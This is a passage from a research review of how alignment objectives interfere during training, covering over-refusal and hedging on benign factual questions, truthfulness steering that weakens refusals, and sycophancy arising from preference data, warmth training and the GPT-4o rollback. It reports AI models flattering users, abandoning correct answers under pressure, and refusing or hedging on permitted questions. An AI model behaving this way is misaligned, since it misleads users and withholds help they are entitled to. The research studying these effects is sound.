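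Plaut measured how much of the first objective's gain survived the second stage. For objective $A$ followed by objective $B$, with $Q_A$ as the score on $A$, the measure is

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{Q_A(A \text{ then } B) - Q_A(B \text{ only})}{Q_A(A \text{ only}) - Q_A(B \text{ only})}$$

A value of 0% means that $B$ erased the gain from the earlier training, and 100% means that all of it survived. The table gives Plaut's figures and the same measure calculated from the other two studies' results.

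| Experiment | What the researchers scored | Harmlessness persistence | Helpfulness persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Accuracy on fixed responses | 78% | 62% |
| Bhandari and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | Accuracy on fixed responses | 101% | 38% |
| Huang and colleagues | Generated answers | 35% | 64% |
| Plaut | Agents' actions | 84% | 4–11% |

Neither objective is consistently more durable. The two experiments with PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness pairs differ especially widely, since harmlessness persisted fully on fixed responses but by about a third in generated answers. If the disputed 56.5% were 66.5%, persistence in generated answers would still be only 54%. The choice of helpfulness data may explain the gap, since PKU-SafeRLHF's own helpfulness pairs also improved harmlessness while UltraFeedback's reduced it. It may also be that the model kept ranking refusals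 higher while complying in its own answers, as the Manacá model did after DPO. These results can't separate the two explanations, but they are a good reason not to treat preference accuracy as a measure of safe behaviour.

Plaut's result also has several possible explanations. He suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap in these tasks, so a safety-trained agent may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness. For example, an agent that checks the dose before changing it can score well on both. He also couldn't rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. The results varied between models, and helpfulness persistence reached 40% for Phi 4 in one setting. The overall pattern is more credible because he repeated the experiment with three random seeds and judged each model with an evaluator that had not supplied its training labels, but it still comes from a single benchmark.

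Changing the order of the objectives didn't remove the trade-off in Plaut's experiment. Across all the training combinations, differences in safety accounted for 77% of the variation in helpfulness, and models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. Training on the average of the safety and helpfulness scores followed the same trend, even though the training data included agents that were both safe and helpful. That run had far fewer usable pairs, so a larger dataset might have produced a better result.

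Developers who train in stages have no general rule for choosing the order. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trains a model through a sequence of reinforcement learning stages, and reports that the best order depends on the model's behaviour and that strict instruction-following can compete with human preferences. It seeks an order that limits interference, then uses a later distillation stage to recover skills that earlier stages damaged. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) chooses the order more systematically, for small models learning social tasks. It measures how training on each task affects the others, finds that many of the effects are strongly one-directional, and uses the measurements to order the tasks.

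## Safety refusals, factual answers and hedging

Someone who asks when the Eiffel Tower opened should get a date. Harmlessness training could instead make the model refuse as if the question were dangerous, abstain by claiming not to know, or hedge by giving the right year, 1889, and then suggesting that the user consult a historian. Honesty training could weaken safety if a model that learns to state facts more readily also states ones it should withhold. Researchers have measured refusals on benign questions but have barely studied hedging. The most striking evidence that truthfulness harms safety comes from altering a model's internal activations, which is very different from training on preference pairs.

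### Refusals on TruthfulQA

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, compared five ways of training a model to be both helpful and harmless. They then measured refusals on TruthfulQA, whose benign questions give a model little reason to refuse.

Their own method starts from a model that has had only supervised training and uses DPO to make four versions of it. One version learns from the helpfulness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, and another learns from the same pairs with the labels swapped, which makes it less helpful. Subtracting the second version's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector, $\phi_{\text{help}}$. The harmlessness pairs give $\phi_{\text{harm}}$ in the same way, and the final model adds both vectors to the starting parameters:

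$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}}$$

A developer can change the two strengths, written $\eta$, without further training. Liang and colleagues set both to 1 in their main comparison.

Two of the other methods, Safe-RLHF and Reward Soup, use PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Safe-RLHF maximises a helpfulness reward while limiting a harmfulness score, and Reward Soup trains one policy per objective and averages the policies' parameters. BFPO adjusts the DPO loss according to which responses are safe. Safety-first DPO uses the helpfulness label when both responses are safe and the harmlessness label otherwise. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and its last row shows a variant of the preference vectors made with PPO.

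| Method | Refusal score on TruthfulQA | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 0.212 | 5.44 |
| Reward Soup | 0.189 | 5.57 |
| Preference vectors (DPO) | 0.101 | 3.25 |
| Safety-first DPO | 0.067 | −0.45 |
| BFPO | 0.065 | −1.59 |
| Preference vectors (PPO) | 0.698 | 5.93 |

Models with higher harmlessness scores mostly refused more, so the DPO methods may have refused less because they had learned less about safety. Liang and colleagues instead suspect that reinforcement learning over-optimised harmlessness, a problem Bai and colleagues found in their own policies. The last row gives this idea some support, because the PPO vectors scored only slightly higher on harmlessness than Reward Soup but had a refusal score more than three times as high. The PPO vectors also scored higher on helpfulness than the DPO vectors (2.47 compared with 2.00), so an automatic helpfulness score can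 fail to reflect a large rise in refusals.

These figures don't strictly measure interference, because there is no refusal score for the model before preference training and every method learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. The scores also mix refusals with hedging. The judge, GPT-4o, rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be a refusal, and its instructions listed disclaimers and deflections as signs of refusal. An average of 0.2 could mean that the model refused one question in five, or that it added mild disclaimers to most of its answers. Some of those disclaimers may have been correct, since the right answer to many TruthfulQA questions is that a popular belief has no support.

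### What happens over the stages of training

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, tracked refusals across training stages. They tested 26 models on questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the models' answers with the average human response. Twenty-nine of the questions covered topics that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model refused 9.3% of these after supervised training, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

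Zahraei and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options just as they began to refuse. On the sensitive questions, these withheld answers were slightly closer to the survey results than the answers the models gave (0.718 compared with 0.690). Part of this gap may exist because the models refused most often on LGBTQ+ topics, where they were fairly accurate when they did answer.

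Models that had finished training refused to answer sensitive survey questions 23.9% of the time, and even benign ones, such as how important family is, 12.4% of the time. But these questions ask for opinions rather than facts about dates or chemistry, and a model may have good reason not to claim an opinion. The models also learned many things besides safety at each training stage, so refusal pairs may not have caused the increase. The extra refusals on sensitive questions showed no clear relation to model size, and GPT-5 had almost none while also giving the most accurate answers to those questions. A large model can evidently avoid this problem, though the comparison can't show which part of GPT-5's training made the difference.

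*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tested this more directly by tracking a model during supervised training on toxic prompts paired with refusals. In the early and middle phases, the model's probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10%. This is evidence that refusals spread to unrelated prompts, though the ordinary prompts weren't specifically factual and the effect may have been smaller by the end of training.

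Factual accuracy can fall even when a model can't refuse. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after RLHF. Most of the drop came from the supervised stage, so preference pairs don't seem to be the main cause.

### The missing experiment on hedging

There seems to be no published experiment that adds refusal pairs to an otherwise fixed training mix and measures hedging or calibration on factual questions. Existing measures also classify hedged answers differently. Suppose a model replies, "It was probably 1889, but I can't be certain." *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention. The judge in the preference-vector study might give the reply a moderate refusal score. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues,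 2026) would count it as an attempted answer. The same rise in hedging could therefore appear as more abstention in one study and as no change in another.

A suitable experiment would train two models, one with the refusal pairs and one without, but otherwise identically. It would test both on questions that the starting model answers correctly, and count refusals, claims of ignorance and needless caveats separately. It would also have to measure calibration, because accuracy alone won't reveal an underconfident model. The small factuality gain of harmlessness-only reward models can't replace this test, because those models score answers rather than write them.

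Suresh and colleagues have some related evidence from prompts. They gave models that interpret images 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the images, and in one condition added an instruction to refuse harmful requests but answer benign ones normally. With the instruction before the question, refusals by a 2-billion-parameter InternVL3 model rose from 13.9% to 27.1%, yet only 1.3% of its responses gave safety as the reason. The instruction apparently made the model more reluctant to answer in general. It barely changed the behavior of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Many of the extra refusals were appropriate because the questions were unanswerable, and an instruction may not have the same effect as training.

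### Shared signals inside the model

Refusal and abstention would be more likely to interfere if a model represented them the same way. Researchers test this by computing a direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it declines and on prompts it answers. Adding the direction to the activations makes the model decline more often, and removing it makes the model decline less often.

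*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusing for safety and declining for lack of knowledge share a dominant direction. Representations derived from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals more readily than the other way around. If training behaves the same way, training on safety refusal pairs should affect abstention more than training on abstention pairs affects safety. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports partly shared directions and extends the comparison to ambiguous questions.

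The overlap is far from complete. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the safety direction almost eliminated over-refusal on benign prompts, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety, such as incomplete questions. These experiments make it plausible that the effects of safety training spread to factual questions, but they were done on finished models, so they can't show how far the effects spread in practice.

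### Steering a model towards the truth

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) used a similar intervention to test how truthfulness affects safety. They trained a very small LoRA adapter to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which produced a single "hallucination direction" in Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion parameters). Steering the model's activations the opposite way should make its answers more truthful. They then measured accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and the rate of harmful responses to AdvBench and StrongReject, two sets of harmful requests.

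| Steering towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful responses, AdvBench | Harmful responses, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The strongest setting nearly doubled accuracy but made the model comply with about three-quarters of the AdvBench requests. A milder setting of 2 raised harmful responses on AdvBench to only 2.2% but improved accuracy by just 1.2 points. No setting in the table gives a large gain in truthfulness with only a small loss of safety.

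The loss of safety may be due less to truthfulness than to the size of the intervention. Pushing activations far enough in almost any direction could damage a model's refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the hallucination direction itself only up to a strength of 1, and the table doesn't compare it with random directions of the same size. Some of the harmful responses they quote begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm'd be happy to", a sign that the steering had disrupted the model's language as well as its refusals.

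Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern with two existing methods for making models more truthful. One of these, ITI, strengthens the activity of attention heads (components that pass information from earlier words to later ones) linked to truthful answers. With ITI, Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters gave harmful responses to 26.0%, 8.9% and 20.6% of AdvBench requests. The researchers don't list rates for the same models without ITI, but Llama 2's chat models are unusually cautious, so ITI probably did raise the rates. If so, larger size didn't protect the model from this kind of intervention.

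### Overlapping attention heads

To explain the loss of safety, Mahmoud and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time and measured how much the log-probabilities of a wrong answer and a right answer fell. For each head, they calculated

$$C = I_{\text{wrong}} - I_{\text{right}}$$

where $I$ is the fall in log-probability for that answer. A positive $C$ means that the head supports the wrong answer more than the right one. They repeated the calculation with harmful requests, using a refusal and a harmful response as the two options, to find heads that support refusal.

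Many attention heads that supported false answers also supported refusals. Steering towards truthfulness weakened these heads, which could explain why the model made fewer factual errors and refused less. When Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the top 20 overlapping heads directly, harmful responses rose sharply.

That experiment confirms that the heads matter for refusal, but gives little evidence about whether they also cause false answers. The method of finding the heads is also questionable, because both searches used questions with options labelled A and B. A head that helps with multiple-choice questions in general could therefore appear in both lists. The paper doesn't report how much overlap chance alone would produce, although Tanwar and Atanasova made that comparison for neurons in reward models.

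The proposed fix tries to preserve refusal while a model learns something else. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Mahmoud and colleagues identified features linked to refusal in the overlapping heads and discarded any that were also linked to false answers. During fine-tuning, they removed the part of each gradient $g$ that lay in the space $S$ of the remaining refusal features:

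$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_S(g)$$

Here $\Pi_S(g)$ is the projection of the gradient onto that space. The update can then change other features while leaving the refusal features unchanged, at least to first order.

### What fine-tuning did

The fine-tuning experiments used supervised examples from a commonsense question-answering dataset, with no preference pairs and no steering. Their results were much less dramatic.

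| Training of Llama 3 | Harmful responses, AdvBench | TruthfulQA accuracy | Average on seven reasoning and language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77% | 34.8% | 67.2% |
| Standard supervised training | 9.23% | 34.6% | 68.7% |
| LoRA | 2.88% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| LoRA with the fix | 0.58% | 36.5% | 75.1% |

The TruthfulQA scores here come from a different test format and aren't comparable with those in the steering table. LoRA training increased harmful responses by about 2 percentage points, or roughly ten requests in 500, and standard training increased them by more than 8. Truthfulness fell slightly in both cases, so greater truthfulness can't explain the loss of safety. Training on harmless data can weaken safeguards in other ways, as the earlier experiments on narrow tasks showed.

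The fix kept harmful responses at about their original level and reduced performance only slightly. Protecting randomly chosen features instead left the AdvBench rate at 3.08%, so the choice of features seems to matter. Mahmoud and colleagues also claim a gain of about 19 points in average task performance over standard training, but they base this on an average of 56.15% for standard training. The seven scores in their table actually average 68.7%, which reduces the gain to about 6 points.

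### Honesty pairs and safety

There is less evidence on this direction from preference training itself, and the results differ. Liang and colleagues added an honesty vector to a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters that already had helpfulness and harmlessness vectors. The honesty pairs came from UltraFeedback and were meant to reward a model for recognising the limits of its knowledge. The first two vectors had raised the harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59, and the honesty vector lowered it only to 3.37, while the helpfulness score rose from 1.39 to 2.27. Adding a vector for emotionally supportive counselling instead lowered the honesty score from −1.17 to −1.86, so supportive pairs may endanger honesty more than honesty pairs endanger safety.

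By contrast, truthfulness training in *OrthAlign* made the model much less safe. It came after safety training and could overwrite it, whereas Liang and colleagues trained each vector separately. The two studies also measured safety differently. An average harmlessness score can stay high while a minority of responses become much worse, but a count of harmful responses would reveal the change.

### How far abstention training spreads

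Abstention training can have narrow effects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted factual errors into two kinds. In the first, the model has learned little about the subject and makes up an answer, such as a birthplace for an obscure person. In the second, it follows a strong but misleading association, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. They used supervised examples to train a Llama 3 model to decline 1,000 questions that had produced the first kind of error and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right.

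On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that led to invented answers, but only 28% of those that led to misleading associations and 29.5% of those it could answer correctly. Because the last two rates are nearly the same, the training seems not to have taught the model to distinguish misleading associations from correct answers. The model learned to abstain when a subject was unfamiliar. Training on misleading associations worked poorly even on new questions of the same kind, of which the model declined only 33%. Cheang and colleagues explain this by showing that such errors produce internal activations very similar to those behind correct answers.

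Whether a model abstains can also depend on a particular instruction. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer, with half of the training prompts including an instruction to do so. Without that instruction at test time, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

Training on correctly matched refusals can make a model abstain more selectively. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether evidence supports a causal claim, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. In 40 test cases with flawed evidence and a prompt to act on the analysis, correct refusals rose from 25% to 100%. False refusals on 281 sound claims fell from 8.9% to 1.1%. When Yin repeated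 the training with the answers shuffled among the claims, the model refused 91.1% of the sound claims. Both training runs used the same answers, so the difference came from whether each refusal was paired with the right claim.

The supervised stage alone also reached 100%, so the reward training may have added nothing. All but five of the sound claims came from the same distribution as the training data, and an automatic judge counted the false refusals. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to abstain selectively on familiar kinds of problems, but ordinary factual questions from many subjects would be a much harder test.

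Suresh and colleagues also found little over-refusal after training models to abstain on unanswerable questions about images. DPO raised refusals on those questions from 34.7% to 88.7% in the Qwen model, but only from 26.6% to 31.1% in an 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 model. None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, although these requests differ greatly from the training questions. After DPO, up to 24.1% of the Qwen model's responses combined refusal language with an attempted answer. With ORPO, another preference method, this rose to 33.2% in the smallest model. This is some of the closest evidence that preference training can produce hedging, but the preference pairs taught abstention rather than safety, and the questions were unanswerable.

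Other abstention training reduces correct answers far more. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align, a set of models that learned through preference optimisation to answer only from retrieved documents. The 7-billion-parameter version correctly abstained on 89.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 57.0% before the training, but it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones. Its answer accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. Some of this loss follows directly from what the preference pairs rewarded, because the benchmark also requires models to use knowledge from their original training, which the Trust-Align models were trained to ignore.

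Training a model to abstain can reduce its accuracy much less when the training data include more ordinary answers. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), raising the share of abstention examples from 10% to 50% increased a Llama 3.1 model's abstention rate by nearly 53%, while its accuracy on general questions fell by 6.2%.

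## How training for other goals changes sycophancy

A model that can answer a question correctly may still abandon its answer when a user disagrees. Several training objectives could encourage this sycophancy. People who label responses for helpfulness may prefer responses that agree with them, and training a model to sound supportive may make it less likely to correct users. Harmlessness training could reduce sycophancy, because it trains the model to refuse some requests, which also disappoints users.

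### Whether labellers reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), is a major source of the view that human labels cause sycophancy. They tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all of them tended to adjust their answers and feedback to suit the user. To look for a cause, they had GPT-4 describe 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted which response the labeller had chosen from these features.

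The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Labellers also favoured truthful responses, so the pairs both encouraged and discouraged sycophancy.

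Tests of the reward model behind Claude 2 gave mixed results too. On a set of 266 misconceptions, it gave a higher score to a persuasive answer that agreed with the user than to a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Yet when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some kinds increased during reinforcement learning, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began.

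Users are often right, so preferring responses that match their beliefs doesn't necessarily mean preferring flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model first judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement, labelling it as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types. The model then scored each response from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples.

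The team graded 41,783 instances from three datasets. Besides HH-RLHF, they used Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The table shows how often the chosen response was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
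|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Among pairs that weren't tied, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This describes HH-RLHF fairly well, since its gap is much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, but Chatbot Arena's largest gap in the table is for moral claims that deserved correction. The exact sizes also depend on which language model does the grading. Two other graders often disagreed with the first about which response was more agreeable, although all three found a positive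 gap in every dataset.

Labels that correctly favour agreement on some prompts could make a model sycophantic on others, which would be a clear case of interference. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when labels systematically favour responses matching the user's stance, a reward model can learn that agreement is good in general, and policy training then amplifies the error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels without training on them, so their results don't show whether this happens.

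### Rewarding supportive values

In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did train a model, but with another language model's scores in place of human labels. They chose 20 values, including empathy, courtesy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write two scoring rubrics for each, one that emphasised the value and one that suppressed it in favour of its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 Instruct (3 billion parameters) separately on each rubric for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

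Models trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test messages on average, compared with 36.93% for the suppressing rubrics and 37.89% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The 2.95-point difference between the paired rubrics is small, but the emphasising rubric led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 at the end of training, and might have kept growing with more training.

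The team searched for the values most likely to produce sycophancy. Starting from 3,602 values, they asked a language model to rate how risky each would be to reward. They then tested 200 of the riskier and more common ones in 20 scenarios, each offering a sycophantic response and an appropriate one. For each value, the model predicted which response a judge who put that value first would prefer. The team chose the final 20 from the values for which the model predicted the sycophantic response at least 85% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding a pleasant-sounding value can increase sycophancy, but its average result is weak evidence of how much a typical value would.

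The team repeated the training with 20 randomly chosen values, using one rubric that emphasised each value and another that suppressed it. Which rubric made the model more sycophantic depended on the value. Emphasising "self-expression" made the model more sycophantic than suppressing it did, while emphasising "realistic expectations" or "clinical precision" made it less so.

The rubrics also explain part of the result. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", while the rubric that suppressed empathy rewarded factual accuracy. The comparison is therefore close to one between rewarding agreement and rewarding honesty. An empathy rubric that rewarded both kindness and correction might have had a different effect.

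On harmlessness, the search gives little reason to expect a safety reward to encourage flattery. Safety had one of the two lowest scores of the 200 values in the scenario test. The sycophantic response was predicted to win 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias, though this is one model's guess about how a judge would behave.

### Training for warmth

Training a model to sound warmer can make it more sycophantic, even when the training responses keep their factual content. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer tone without changing their meaning. They trained five models on the rewrites, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version on medical questions, general knowledge,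 common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The warm models' error rate was 7.43 points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The warm models already made more mistakes when users expressed no opinion, so only the growth in the gap measures extra sycophancy. By that measure, about 4 of the 11 points came from greater deference to the user and the rest from a general loss of accuracy.

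Warmth is the likely cause of the higher error rates. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so further training on these conversations wasn't enough to cause the increase. However, the warm and cold rewrites may differ in other ways, and the researchers compared only 50 of the warm rewrites with the original conversations to check that they preserved the content.

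The warm models also did about as well as their originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from an 8.6-point drop on one test for the smallest model. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed most of the problem.

The warmth experiment used supervised training, so its figures don't measure how much damage preference pairs for warmth would do. In the closest preference result, Liang and colleagues added a supportive counselling vector to a 3-billion-parameter model, and its honesty score fell. The warmth experiment's main strength is that it tested a range of model sizes. Every model lost accuracy, so the loss isn't just a weakness of small ones.

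### Sycophancy from pairs that don't show it

Preference pairs can make a model more sycophantic even when the chosen responses are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an openly documented 7-billion-parameter model. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" or "An expert in this field says that answer is definitely wrong." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised training and 32% after DPO.

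The DPO data did not appear to reward giving in to users. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the chosen response did not wrongly back down in any of them. About 6% of chosen responses and about 6% of rejected responses agreed with a stance the user had taken. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen response 10.6% of the time.

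Sycophancy after training depends more on which model wrote the responses than on what they say. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give way when challenged. DPO teaches a model to favour whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, which could include subtle traces of the larger model's habits. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on this half alone, its sycophancy rate was 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels, with the same prompts and responses, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

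Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of writer models, the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger writer models were usually both more capable and more sycophantic, so some other difference between the writers may explain part of this relationship. The results with swapped labels still show that it matters which response is labeled as chosen, and supervised training on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that DPO did.

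Filtering barely reduced sycophancy because the signal was spread so thinly. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible for the change, using a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour. Training on about 75,000 random pairs from the half written by the two Qwen models reproduced the full effect. Blank and colleagues suggest using models with similar sycophancy rates to write the responses, or having a judge select responses from a large pool of models. Giving way when challenged is one form of sycophancy that can follow DPO. Another appears on prompts about pseudo-physics.

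### Where sycophancy enters training

DPO can make models more or less sycophantic. Blank and colleagues found a slight decrease when they tested the official Tülu 3 models, whose DPO responses came from a varied pool, but the rate more than doubled when they repeated DPO with responses from the two Qwen models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also saw DPO reduce sycophancy under challenge in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 this sycophancy rose at every stage after pretraining.

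Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of openly released models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from pretraining to final release, and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. When the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, even models that had only been pretrained moved towards it, and they moved further when it came from a professor than from a stranger described as unreliable. This deference must come from pretraining.

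In conversation, by contrast, most of the pretrained models that could be tested kept the large majority of their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with further training gave up more answers than its pretrained version did, including models that had only been through supervised training. So models can learn to give way without preference pairs, though preference pairs can strengthen or weaken the behaviour.

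Counting changed answers can also mislead. Let $a$ be the model's own answer, $b$ the one the user suggests, and $p_0$ the probabilities before the suggestion. The model starts with a lead of

$$\text{lead} = \log p_0(a) - \log p_0(b)$$

and the suggestion's push is the amount by which it reduces that lead. The model switches to $b$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but leaves a lead of 4 intact.

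Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the typical lead of a model's top answer over the runner-up roughly 2 to 20 times as large. Many trained models therefore changed fewer answers after a suggestion in the prompt, even though the suggestion shifted their preferences between answers just as much. Preference pairs that only made a model more confident would appear to reduce sycophancy in the same way, but would also make its wrong answers harder to correct.

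### Whether sycophancy and refusal move together

If sycophancy leads a model to help with harmful requests, reducing it should make the model refuse more of them. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal*, tested this on three Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was more active in sycophantic answers than in independent ones. They then trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones, with and without adding the feature to the model's activations.

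Adding the feature during training should leave the model less sycophantic once the researchers remove it for testing. The feature already makes sycophantic answers more likely, so the weights need to change less during training. In the largest model, this cut the share of sycophantic responses by 53.5 percentage points, or 62.0%, compared with ordinary training.

In the largest model, refusals of plainly worded harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points (2.1%), or about five of the 296 requests. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusals fell by 7.1 points. Training with the feature subtracted made all three models more sycophantic but hardly changed their refusals. Adding random features could also match the gains in refusal, so the largest model's small improvement may be unrelated to sycophancy.

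The results were different when the user applied pressure. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to each harmful request, urging the model to comply through praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. The table gives the percentage-point changes in the refusal rate for these versions.

| Model size | Ordinary sycophancy training, compared with the original model | Training with the feature added, compared with ordinary training |
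|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | −7.8 | +17.6 |
| 9 billion | −25.3 | +14.5 |
| 35 billion | −27.7 | +26.4 |

In the largest model, adding the feature restored about 95% of the refusals that sycophancy training had removed. Resisting flattery may matter more when the request contains flattery. But the researchers selected the models for this test separately, and some training settings were exploratory. The largest model in the table gained about 5 points on plainly worded requests, while the one described above gained 1.7, so the two sets of results come from different models.

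The feature may also represent more than eagerness to please. One of the seven kinds of prompt used to find it was harmful requests, with compliance counted as the sycophantic answer, so the feature could partly encode compliance with harmful requests. That would make the recovery less surprising, but the weak effect on plainly worded requests more striking.

Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth experiment also suggests that sycophancy and refusal can change separately. Their warm models deferred more to mistaken users but refused harmful requests about as often as before. Neither study used preference pairs or measured how adding refusal data affects sycophancy, so the effect of harmlessness pairs on sycophancy is still largely untested.

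### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

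The earlier covariance rule for combined rewards shows how this could happen. If $a$ measures how sycophantic a response is, average sycophancy changes in proportion to

$$\lambda_{\text{main}}\,\text{Cov}(a, r_{\text{main}}) + \lambda_{\text{user}}\,\text{Cov}(a, r_{\text{user}})$$

Suppose the first covariance is −0.3 and the second is +0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum is −0.14, so sycophancy falls. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the sum to +0.02, so sycophancy rises even though neither reward has changed. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account describes the mechanism without giving weights or measurements.

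The rollback is a valuable case because it involved a large, widely used model, but it had no control. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. To show that the user ratings were responsible, researchers would have to train the same update without them. Measuring how much of the effect came from the ratings would require removing the other changes one at a time.

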